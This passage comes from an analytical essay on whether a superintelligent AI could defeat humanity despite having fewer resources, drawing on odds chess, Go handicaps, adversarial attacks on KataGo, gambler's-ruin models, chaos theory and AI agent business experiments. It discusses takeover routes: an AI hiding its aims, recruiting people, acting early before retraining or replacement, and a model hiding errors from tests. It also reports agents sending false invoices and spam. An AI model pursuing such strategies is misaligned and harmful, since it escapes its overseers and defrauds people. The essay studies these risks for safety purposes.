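### Grandmasters with an extra piece

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports two matches at knight odds that give the clearest evidence that training made a difference. In March 2024, grandmaster David Navara played an ordinary Leela network that the developers had only adjusted for play against a weaker opponent. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, played a network trained for odds games. In the games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 and Liang scored 2 out of 10.

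The next table gives later results at various handicaps. The times are for the human, with the seconds added after each move. The scores for Joel Benjamin, a former US champion with a FIDE rating of 2473, come from practice games that Kaufman (2024) listed before Benjamin's match. Hikaru Nakamura was among the top few players in the world. Kaufman also reported Nakamura's matches, including the one at knight odds in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the long games, which took place at a club in that city. Jeffery Xiong's score is from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

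| Leela starts without | Time | Human side | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura, 16 games | 12.5% |
| Knight | 10 min + 3 s | Benjamin, 77 games | 10% |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura, 14 games | 32% |
| Rook | 10 min + 3 s | Benjamin | 28% |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 club players, 31 games | 29% |
| Queen, but human lacks a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Xiong, 34 games | 59% |
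| Queen | About 1 min | Nakamura | 50% |
| Queen | 10 min + 3 s | Benjamin | 94% |

Nakamura did unusually well at knight odds. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 blitz games against the same version, without a win. In March 2026, Xiong won a $300 prize for being the first player to beat the bot over at least 30 games. Several other grandmasters tried and failed, and Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day.

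*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, had instead predicted that a grandmaster would "reliably crush" AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that beat Stockfish in 2017, if AlphaZero played without its queen. The essay rates AlphaZero at about 3500 and values a pawn at about 200 rating points, so it expects AlphaZero without its queen to play like someone rated 1500. Against such a player, the Elo formula gives a grandmaster rated 2500 an expected 99.7% of the points.

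Benjamin beat the bot heavily, but his 94% score corresponds to an advantage of about 480 points, not 1,000. That means LeelaQueenOdds plays him roughly like someone rated about 2000. The prediction may well be right about AlphaZero, since nobody trained it to give odds, and it is probably right about any current program if the grandmaster has hours to think. But the essay draws the wider conclusion that superhuman skill can't make up for a missing queen, and it did at one minute a game against one of the best fast players alive.

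The essay went wrong partly by assuming that a pawn is always worth the same number of rating points. At 200 points per pawn, a program that starts without its queen should be 1,200 points weaker than one that starts without a knight, because a queen is worth six pawns more. The Leela developers estimated in 2024 that each pawn's worth of material changed the bot's results by only about 70 rating points, which would make the gap 420 points. People can't use the extra material well enough to get its full value.

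Whittington, a chess programmer, objects in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that fast games prove nothing, because anybody can make stupid mistakes at that speed. Another participant in the discussion points out that the human would always win from such a position with correct play, so the bot needs a blunder even to draw. Both are right that the bots depend on human error, but a superintelligence that started with fewer resources than we have would depend on it too, and the table suggests that good players make enough errors for this to work.

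The long games in Jerusalem also answer part of Whittington's objection. The humans had 90 minutes each. The bot played without one of its rooks, at blitz speed, against up to twelve of them at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, that gives it a rating of 2321, which is 155 points above its opponents' average of 2166. According to Leela Chess Zero, few of its wins came from obvious blunders. The bot kept the position so complicated that people eventually overlooked something. In computer analysis, every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, while some players with 90 to 92% lost. Many of the players were teenagers who may have been stronger than their ratings.

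More time still helps the weaker player a lot. At rook odds, the bot had a performance rating of 2909 against top grandmasters in blitz, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. The developers estimate that in long games a fair opponent would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds, so the best grandmasters should still win with an extra knight if they have time to think. When Benjamin played eight long games at knight odds in January 2025, the bot did badly on the first day. Kaufman then let it examine 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, reasoning that Benjamin could now see further than the opponent the bot was set up to face. The bot won the rest of the match by one game, though Kaufman admits this may have been luck.

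After an early encounter with the queen-odds bot, one player wrote on Lichess that "it seemed to us we were playing against God". The same player and some friends later won a few games by staying calm, keeping the position simple and trading pieces, much the same method that worked for titotal. A player can use this method to limit what the stronger side can do without understanding what it is planning.

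### How many stones God could give

Go players have long asked how they would do against God, meaning a player who never makes a mistake. They measure differences in strength in handicap stones, and one rank is worth about one stone. A participant in BobMyers's 2005 discussion *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* quotes Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*, which says most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals. The book adds that one professional reportedly wouldn't bet his life against God without a four-stone handicap.

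The extra stone makes sense, because a fair handicap gives each side an even chance, and few people would stake their lives on that. But it may not add much safety. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether a player who is one stone stronger wins 67% or 83% of games. If God really is three stones stronger, a professional with four would survive between 67% and 83% of the time. In a conflict with a machine, we should likewise want a larger advantage than the one that would give us an even chance.

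BobMyers tried to estimate God's strength from post-game analysis. When professionals analyse a finished game, they often find a move that would have won it for the loser. If they find one in half of all lost games, a player with the benefit of that analysis would win 75% of the time instead of 50%, which BobMyers took to be worth about a stone and a half. He then guessed that God's margin over professionals is three times as large, which gives four and a half stones. Another participant doubted that analysis finds a clear win so often, since the winner could have improved on earlier moves too.

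Go programs have since made it possible to estimate more directly how much material skill can offset. In January 2018, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against Tencent's program Fine Art and resigned after 77 moves. Two years later, Vargo (*KataGo*, 2020) tested KataGo, a leading open-source program, against a copy of itself, limiting the copy's search until it was about as strong as a program thought to play at professional level. The full program gave the copy three stones and won 24 games to 11. With a longer search, it gave five stones and won 6 to 4.

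KataGo's author warned that this probably overestimated the handicap, because the weakened copy played as if it faced an equal, whereas a professional with extra stones would play safe. He supplied a version that played as if its opponent was stronger whenever it received stones. When Vargo repeated the tests with this version, the change helped the weaker side more than the handicap alone had. The weaker side won 28 to 7 with three stones and 10 to 0 with five. Against the longer search, it won 6 to 4 with three.

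These tests suggest that the strongest programs of 2020 could give a professional two or three stones, though no professional took part in them. Wilcox's sources expected God, meaning a perfect player, to be able to give a similar handicap. Since a perfect player would be at least as strong as KataGo, their estimate may be slightly low, depending on how much stronger than the programs a perfect player would be.

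However, chess suggests that the handicap a perfect player could give depends on whether it can predict its opponent's mistakes. A player who knew only the best move in every position would assume that the opponent will also play perfectly, and with a large enough handicap every move loses on that assumption. A player who also knew which mistakes a professional was about to make could give many more stones. The three-stone estimate reflects the advantage of knowing Go more than the advantage of knowing the opponent.

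### Amateurs who beat superhuman programs

Weaker players can exploit mistakes too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, with no handicap. Yet human amateurs can beat the program.

The attacking program's main trick is to leave a small group of stones for KataGo to surround. KataGo's stones form a ring around the group, and the attacking program slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and then loses so many stones that it loses the game. People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, beat a KataGo bot in 14 games out of 15 without help from a computer. The trick also works against other leading Go programs.

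The Elo formula assumes that every player's strength can be placed on a single scale, and these results violate that assumption. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo, so no set of Elo ratings can predict all three results. Being "far stronger than us" is therefore not quite enough for premise 2, even within one game, because a system can be far stronger against ordinary opponents and still lose to someone who knows its weakness.

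KataGo's developers tried to remove the weakness by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others. The second repeatedly trained KataGo against new attackers, and the third replaced its network with one of a different design. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all three. Many of these attackers used variations of the same ring.

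It would be rash to count on finding a similar blind spot in a hostile superintelligence. The researchers' program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could lose to it an enormous number of times while learning. People in a real conflict might get one attempt, against an opponent that noticed what they were doing. The result is more encouraging for developers, who have copies of their systems and can look for blind spots before anything goes wrong. It also gives them a reason to worry about using one AI to guard another, since the guard may have a blind spot that the other system can find.

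*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that an AI might win a fight for control of the future without being better than people at everything. Stockfish beats every human, even though it doesn't understand every position better than every human does. An AI's weaknesses would therefore help people only if someone could steer the conflict towards them.

### What games leave out

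Both players in chess and Go can see the whole board, but in a conflict between people and a machine, each side would have secrets. The machine might hide its capabilities or goals, and people might hide how they were monitoring it. titotal thinks that secret information favours the more intelligent party overall. This is plausible, but people would start with one informational advantage, because developers can inspect a system and choose what information it receives about its surroundings.

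The rules of a game also prevent invention. Stockfish can't design a new piece, and no discovery during the game can reduce the value of 39 points of material. Outside games, a new weapon or a flaw in widely used software can make an opponent's resources useless or allow someone else to take control of them. This is probably the most serious reason to think that handicap chess understates what a superintelligence could do, and it is also the hardest to quantify.

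Chess pieces don't change sides, but Cortés won largely because other people's soldiers joined him. A machine with few resources could likewise gain more by persuasion, payment or threats, so each side's material at the start might be a poor guide to what it will have later. Alliances could also help people. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with us might defeat a more intelligent one that doesn't, because the human side would have both skill and material.

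Unlike a chess engine made to start without its queen, a hostile AI might be able to wait for a better position. titotal's hopeful case depends on people discovering such an AI while it is still weak. One commenter replies that no superintelligence would reveal a conflict until it had made sure of winning. This assumes that the AI can stay hidden and can safely wait, but its developers may retrain it, replace it or build a rival in the meantime. If it expects that to happen soon, its best option may be to act early from a poor position, where humans' material advantage could still decide the outcome.

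## Resources, time and how large an edge is needed

A small advantage might matter much more in a struggle for control of the world than in a single game of chess, provided the machine survived long enough to use it. Chess is one contest with fixed forces, whereas such a struggle would consist of many contests, over money, computers, laws and weapons, and the winner of one could use the gains in the next.

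### A slight edge over all opposition

The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that a small advantage is enough to make a machine dangerous, whereas the comparisons with gods and beetles suggest that it would need an enormous one. The machine in the essay would take control by making slightly better decisions, slightly more consistently, than any combination of people opposing it. It would not need magic powers or new physics.

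The case rests partly on how the essay defines "intelligence". It traces the word to Latin words for choosing between things, and takes it to mean the ability to decide what happens even against active opposition. Under this definition, building something more intelligent than all of humanity means handing over control. That makes premise 2 true by definition, but it also makes such a machine harder to recognise, since a system could prove difficult theorems without being intelligent in this sense.

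The essay also argues from competitive games, where experts differ from ordinary players mainly in making fewer exploitable mistakes. In one online team game, ratings run from 0 to about 14,000, and an average player is rated 2,000 to 2,500. Every extra 1,500 points triples the odds that a player's team will win, so that advantage turns an even game into a 75% chance of winning. The best players are about eight such steps above average, which gives odds of 3⁸ (6,561) to 1. The author thinks even this is too low, because average players would never find a weakness to exploit.

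But odds of 6,561 to 1 and a 75% chance of winning are both more than a slight edge. A slight edge can give the machine control only through repetition.

### The gambler's ruin

Mathematicians have a standard model of repeated contests, called the gambler's ruin. As an invented illustration, suppose a machine has 10 units of resources and humanity has 1,000. They fight one contest after another, each for a single unit, until one side has everything. The machine wins each contest with probability 0.55. If it starts with *a* units and its opponent with *b*, then

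chance of taking everything = (1 − r^a) / (1 − r^(a+b))

where *r* is the chance of losing a contest divided by the chance of winning it. Here *r* is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Against an opponent with unlimited resources, *r* is also the chance that the machine ever falls one unit below where it is now. To lose everything it has to fall ten times, which has a probability of r¹⁰, or about 13%. The other term, r¹⁰¹⁰, is practically zero. The machine therefore has about an 87% chance of taking everything, compared with 1% if it had no edge.

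Humanity's larger stock hardly helps in this model. If humanity had a million units instead of a thousand, the machine's chance of winning would still be 87%, though it would take much longer to win. The amount the two sides stake on each contest matters more.

| Stake in each contest | Machine's chance of taking everything |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 87% |
| 2 units | 63% |
| 5 units | 33% |
| 10 units | 18% |
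| As much as possible | 2% |

In the last row, the machine stakes everything it has until it owns more than half the total, and after that it stakes only what it still needs. To win without a loss, it needs seven victories in a row, which has a probability of 1.5%. The rest of the 2% comes from runs in which it loses a late contest and recovers. Skill therefore matters more, relative to resources, when contests are many and small than when they are few and large. A casino relies on the same principle when it takes many bets that it can easily afford to lose.

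Small stakes are slow, however. The machine gains a tenth of a unit per contest on average, so winning takes about 10,000 contests, or 27 years at one a day. It could go faster by raising its stakes as its holdings grew. If it always staked a tenth of what it had, it would typically own 900 units after about 900 contests. Most of the risk to the machine comes early. With 10 units, it has a 13% chance of eventually losing everything in one-unit contests, but once it has 30 units the chance is 0.2%.

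The model makes several assumptions that favour the machine:

- The edge stays the same however much people learn from losing.
- Contests are independent, and having more resources doesn't help anyone win a particular contest, although a larger army usually helps in a battle.
- People can't refuse to play, raise the stakes, or produce new resources.

The assumption about stakes seems the least realistic. People who realised they were slowly losing might try to shut the machine down completely, which would force it to risk everything at once. But the model also leaves out ways for the machine to gain, such as inventing something or finding allies.

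The result also depends on which side has the edge. If the machine won 51% of one-unit contests, it would still have a 33% chance of taking everything, but at 49% it would have practically no chance. The slight-edge argument is therefore right that the gap need not be godlike, but it depends on the strong assumption that the machine is better than any opposition, including people with AI tools of their own.

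### What the machine can act through

A machine can't win even a one-unit contest unless it can affect something. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) distinguishes a central system, which does the thinking, from the peripheral systems it uses to change the world, such as weapons, laboratories and words. A central system that couldn't communicate or move anything would be as harmless as a patient with locked-in syndrome.

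Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks that writers on superintelligence focus too much on thinking. Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but it was connected to the Soviet security apparatus, and about a million people died in two years without a war. With the same brain in Switzerland, he could not have killed them. Snakes have tiny brains, yet their bites kill about 100,000 people a year. In his view, some of the peripheral systems that a brain could use to end civilisation already exist, so a hostile superintelligence would be one more actor able to use them.

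He turns this into a formula. Suppose *N* people could each end civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year. Civilisation survives *y* years with probability (1 − P)^(Ny). Setting that to one half gives the median survival time:

median survival = ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P))

If 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year, the median time until it happens is 231 years. Adding one more such actor, human or machine, shortens it by 28 days. If there are already 30,000, the median is 23 years and one more shortens it by less than seven hours.

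These small losses depend on giving a superintelligence the same *P* as a single biologist. Sotos allows for a more dangerous machine by counting an actor with *k* times the usual probability as *k* ordinary actors, an approximation that works as long as no one's annual probability is much above 0.1. A machine 100 times as dangerous as a biologist would still make little difference. A hostile superintelligence with a probability of 0.05 a year, which Sotos also considers, would matter far more. It counts as 50,000 biologists, and adding it to the original 3,000 cuts civilisation's expected median lifetime by 94%, from 231 years to about 13.

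Sotos answers that 50,000 people with the power to end civilisation are more likely, and a more immediate danger, than software with the goal of killing us all. He may be right about which danger comes first, and that would be a good reason to work on biosecurity now. But a superintelligent optimiser would be no less dangerous if it arrived.

He also argues that the more likely people are to end civilisation themselves, the less risk a superintelligence can add. If human actors already have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, no machine can add more than one percentage point. This is correct, but it makes superintelligence look unimportant by assuming that we are nearly doomed without it. Sotos estimates that 180,000 people had sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median survival would be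 only 3.8 years. At that rate, civilisation would have had about a 39% chance of lasting from the paper's publication in August 2021 to December 2026, so our survival is weak evidence that the rate is too pessimistic.

The formula also covers only the destruction of civilisation. It leaves out a machine that gains control gradually and keeps civilisation running for its own purposes, as well as one that helps other actors become more dangerous.

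The distinction between thinking and acting is still useful because it suggests ways to protect ourselves without understanding the machine's plans. Sotos points out that a brilliant plan may require things that don't exist yet, such as billions of doses of a virus or a transmitter every thousand feet, and people have a chance to stop the machine while it obtains them. Safeguards on weapons and laboratories would also protect against human attackers. Communication is much harder to restrict, since people build these systems partly to get answers from them, and a machine that can talk to people can ask them to do things.

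### The invincible hero

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Erik Hoel argues that many problems have no clever shortcut. He complains that people imagine a superintelligence as the hero of a television series, like Doctor Who, who can always think of a way out of a locked box because the writers make sure there is one. Hoel compares the superintelligence's position to the Kobayashi Maru, a training exercise in *Star Trek* that no cadet can win.

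One of Hoel's examples is chess with only a king and pawns against a full set of pieces, and the results of odds chess support him. Another is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. He grants that a machine might think 100 times faster than a person, but its factories wouldn't run 100 times faster. He thinks great human players who started 30 seconds earlier would probably beat it consistently. A lone superintelligence against humanity would be in a much worse position, like a player with a single worker on a map already covered with enemy bases.

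This is a strong objection to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine can win from any starting position. It also fits the bottom row of the table, where a side with few resources has to win several large contests in succession. However, Hoel assumes that the machine is alone and that everybody opposes it from the start.

A patient machine could avoid that situation. *More thoughts on the human-AGI war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts many slow, secret moves, none alarming enough to unite people. These moves would resemble the one-unit contests that favour skill. The post adds that people also have time to prepare, because they can make several moves before any hostile machine can respond.

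Hoel asks how a machine could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. One reader replies that a plan that works in any weather doesn't need a forecast. The reader also mentions Genghis Khan and Alexander the Great, who came closer to conquering the world than Hoel's argument might suggest. But the reader accepts that both were born into ruling families, and this makes them poor examples of someone starting with nothing.

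A machine might also start with some resources, because its developer may be running thousands of copies for customers. Copies could do many jobs at once, and some could survive if people discovered others. In the gambler's ruin, a second independent attempt would raise the machine's chance of success from 87% to 98%. Even at the highest stakes, where each attempt has a 2% chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed more than 60% of the time. This assumes that people learn nothing from the failures, which is implausible after the first few.

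Recruiting people may matter more than copying, since people already have money, legal rights and hands. If recruits doubled the machine's starting stock to 20 units, its chance of eventually losing everything in one-unit contests would fall from 13% to about 2%. Most recruits wouldn't have to know what they were helping with. They might be investors hoping for a profit, or officials wanting better advice than their rivals had.

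Another of Hoel's readers thinks people may hand over control because the machine makes better decisions. Commenters on *Humanity vs AGI will never look like humanity vs AGI* discuss a similar future, in which growth continues and AI systems come to own most of the economy within a few decades. One of them doubts this would involve a conspiracy and suggests it might look like ordinary cultural change, which no one person controls either. People would then have given the machines the bases, so the machines would never have to fight from the hopeless starting position Hoel describes.

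Hoel's objection is therefore most convincing when people identify a hostile machine early and can agree to stop it. Even then, a machine that was very good at finding flaws in software might be able to alter the systems people were relying on, much as Captain Kirk beat the Kobayashi Maru test by secretly reprogramming the simulator.

### Whether better thinking helps over years

Patience is useful only to a machine that can pursue a goal over a long period. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that superior cognition helps as much with long-term goals as with short-term ones. They expect AI to surpass people at tasks such as programming, hacking and parts of scientific discovery. They call the goals of these tasks short-term because someone can judge a piece of software or a bridge design on its own merits. Nobody can judge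 a strategy for a company or country with confidence, however, until people have carried it out.

Their main reason is that prediction gets harder as the horizon lengthens. A better mind with more data can predict further ahead, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, chance events and the reactions of many other people affect the outcome so much that a sophisticated forecast does no better than a simple rule. An AI engineer might therefore far outperform a human engineer, while an AI chief executive would have little advantage over a human one.

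They also think long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose every step in a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, and the system gets a reward only if it completes the plan. It would complete a 100-step plan 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would rarely learn anything useful about which long plans work. A company also can't go back to an earlier point and try a different decision, as a chess program can.

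Barak and Edelman support their view with Swedish army test scores. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored higher, at about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as they did. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above average.

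This is weak evidence. Suppose success as an executive depended equally on 16 unrelated traits, one of them cognitive ability, and companies chose the best candidate in every thousand. The chosen executives would average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, close to the Swedish figure. Yet someone average in the other 15 traits and 14 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability would still be a better choice than most of them. No human is that far ahead, so we can't learn from data on people how much such a lead would help. The Swedish scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 for the smallest firms to 0.85 for the largest.

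A more important reply is that a long-term strategy can be simple. Money, computing power and allies are useful in almost any future, so a machine could keep acquiring them without predicting what would happen in ten years. Each acquisition might be the kind of short task at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that an argument from unpredictability alone would also rule out successful human planning. People do plan successfully, by relying on the parts of the world that are predictable enough.

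Barak and Edelman have a good answer, which is that people would have AI for short tasks too. In their view, the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term goals and people using AI systems that have no such goals. A board could have an AI adviser simulate its options and explain how each would affect sales, then decide for itself. It would not need to trust an AI executive and obey it blindly for years before the strategy made sense. If such tools removed the long-term AI's advantage in each small contest, its chance of winning the gambler's ruin would fall from 87% to 1%.

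That protection depends on people being able to trust their tools. A company might guard its computers with the same model it is guarding against. Training can also accidentally lengthen a system's planning horizon. Suppose a programming system learns to hide its errors from the first round of tests, and its developers discover this a month later and penalise it. They might teach it to stop hiding errors, or just to hide them for longer than a month. Honest assistants with short-term goals would help a great deal, but developers would first need to know how to build them.

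### What AI agents could do in 2026

Barak and Edelman wrote before AI systems could work alone for hours, and later evidence partly tests their argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a human expert. It defines a system's time horizon as the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the trend since 2019 was for time horizons to double about every seven months.

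Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours in January 2026. She predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, although the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would take a little over four years to grow from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours.

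The exact horizons are uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Multiplying the horizon by a given factor also isn't equally difficult at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

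These results count against any claim that AI is good only at brief tasks, but a long programming job is still a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense, because tests can show whether the program works. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), bears more directly on their argument. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models remained weaker where success required judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

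Neither of those tasks takes years, so the important difference in 2026 may be how easily someone can check the work rather than how far ahead the system has to plan. The two often go together, since the results of a ten-year strategy are slow to check. But better ways of judging work could remove the obstacle if the problem is checking, and not if the problem is that the future is unpredictable.

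Running a business comes closer to what Barak and Edelman had in mind. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested language models on managing a simulated vending machine. Every model had some runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in a loop from which it rarely recovered. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in business, later extended the simulation to a full year in *Vending-Bench 2*, and agents can now stay on course for that long. On the leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200.

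Making money from real customers has been harder. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had models invent and run real businesses, including one that printed funeral programmes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, though it made no sales. But very few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours, particularly if they were banned from contacting strangers. The experiment tested how well models could start a business quickly, so it is weak evidence about planning over years.

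*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a harsher experiment with fewer rules. Seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. One had sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and another had sent so much unwanted email that a recipient complained in public. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, one for over 40 hours straight. An agent secretly accumulating power would have to do better than this, although the false invoices show that poor strategists can still cause harm.

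Results from longer projects are mixed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a favourable account of a Stockholm café after two weeks under an AI manager. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Two businesses can't establish much, especially when location and publicity may have mattered more than the manager.

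So far, the evidence fits Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would gain more in engineering than in running companies. It doesn't yet support their explanation, which is that an unpredictable world will stop AI from getting far ahead of good human strategists. The agents in these experiments did worse than ordinary shopkeepers, who face the same unpredictability and often make a living, so the agents have room to improve before they reach any limit that chance might set. A better test would run for years and compare companies run by AI with companies whose human managers had equally good AI advisers.

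## How much room each task leaves above human performance

A machine can surpass the best people at a task only if it is possible to do better than they do. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls the gap between human ability and the best possible ability "headroom". Premise 1 requires a lot of headroom at most tasks. Premise 2 requires it at the tasks that would decide a conflict, and those might be few.

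### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A task can leave little room above human performance because it is easy or because no mind could do it well. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence would only draw against an attentive ten-year-old. AI Impacts gives pinball as an example of the second kind, since nobody can plan a shot that depends on where the ball will go after many bounces. Chess is also hard, but people played it far below the best possible level, and computers have played it better than the best humans since 1997.

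Grace adds that on some tasks people have already made most of the possible gains. She supposes that forks are about 95% as good as they can be, so a machine might improve them faster than human designers do, but it could never make a fork twice as good. She expects much more room where people use clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, people could probably have foreseen that a machine would beat us at arithmetic, because we can hold only a few digits in our heads. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but regards the question as open.

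Competition makes headroom harder to interpret. A slightly better lawyer may win many more cases, so there is always something to gain from outperforming the other side. But if both sides improve, neither gains anything. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as before. The size of a machine's lead in a conflict therefore depends on headroom, but its opponents' tools would affect how long it stayed ahead.

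### How chaos limits prediction

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to argue that some important tasks are too hard for any mind. They start from Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that a vast enough intelligence could calculate the entire future if it knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything. They reply that no physical being knows the present exactly. Unlike an omniscient god, a superintelligence would have to measure things, and in a chaotic system small measurement errors grow exponentially.

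*Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* gives the usual formula for how far ahead anyone can predict such a system:

t = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Here λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow, and an error doubles in a time of ln 2 / λ. If errors double every day, a forecaster who knows an object's position to within a metre can predict it to within a kilometre for about ten days, because the error takes that long to grow a thousandfold.

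Better instruments and faster computers always extend the forecast, but even huge improvements extend it only a little, because its length grows with the logarithm of the precision. Measuring a million times more precisely adds log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, doubling times. In the example, the forecast would last 30 days instead of 10, and a second millionfold improvement would extend it only to 50 days.

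Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out an example with a ball bouncing between three round posts on a flat, frictionless table. Each post has a radius of 2 cm, and they are 5 cm apart. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of where we expected, it meets the curved surface at a slightly different angle. Dividing the sideways error by the radius gives the smallest possible change in that angle. The ball's new direction is off by twice as much, and the error then widens over the 5 cm to the next post. The error after each bounce is therefore at least

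2 × 5 cm / 2 cm = 5

times what it was before. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. By then the ball might miss the post altogether.

By the same calculation, a player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Placing it to within an atom's width, which is a million times more precise, would add fewer than nine bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting much further, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

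### How far ahead anyone could forecast the weather

Heninger and Johnson's main example outside games is the weather, where they say the best simulations do worse than guessing from historical averages after about ten days. The formula alone doesn't explain why a superintelligence couldn't do much better. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that errors in the position and strength of large storm systems double roughly every three days. At that rate, measuring a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by about two months.

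*Predictability*, a physics review, calls the formula "too naive" for realistic systems. One reason is that λ describes the growth of infinitely small errors, whereas real errors have a definite size and may grow at a different rate. Palmer explains that this matters for the weather because storms contain clouds, which contain smaller eddies, and errors in the smaller structures grow faster and then spread to the larger ones.

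Suppose a weather model divides the air into boxes 10 km wide, forecasts well for seven days, and has no source of error except that it treats the air in each box as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes confines the error to smaller scales. But if errors at those scales double twice as fast, the forecast improves by only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the total never exceeds

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

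On this view, no improvement short of perfection would let us forecast more than two weeks ahead, a far lower limit than the simple formula implies. Palmer traces the view to a 1969 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, and adds that nobody had proved that the equations of fluid flow behave this way.

Weather may be predictable further ahead than he thinks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested this using GraphCast, an AI weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the model's starting conditions to bring its forecast as close as possible to the weather that actually followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts remained useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days. Vonich and Hakim argue that no starting conditions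 should have worked this well if small errors destroyed all skill after two weeks.

However, the adjustments may partly have corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, its four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The method also requires data on the later weather, and nobody has found a way to identify such good starting conditions in time to use them in a forecast. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt the two-week limit, but doesn't yet justify expecting monthly forecasts.

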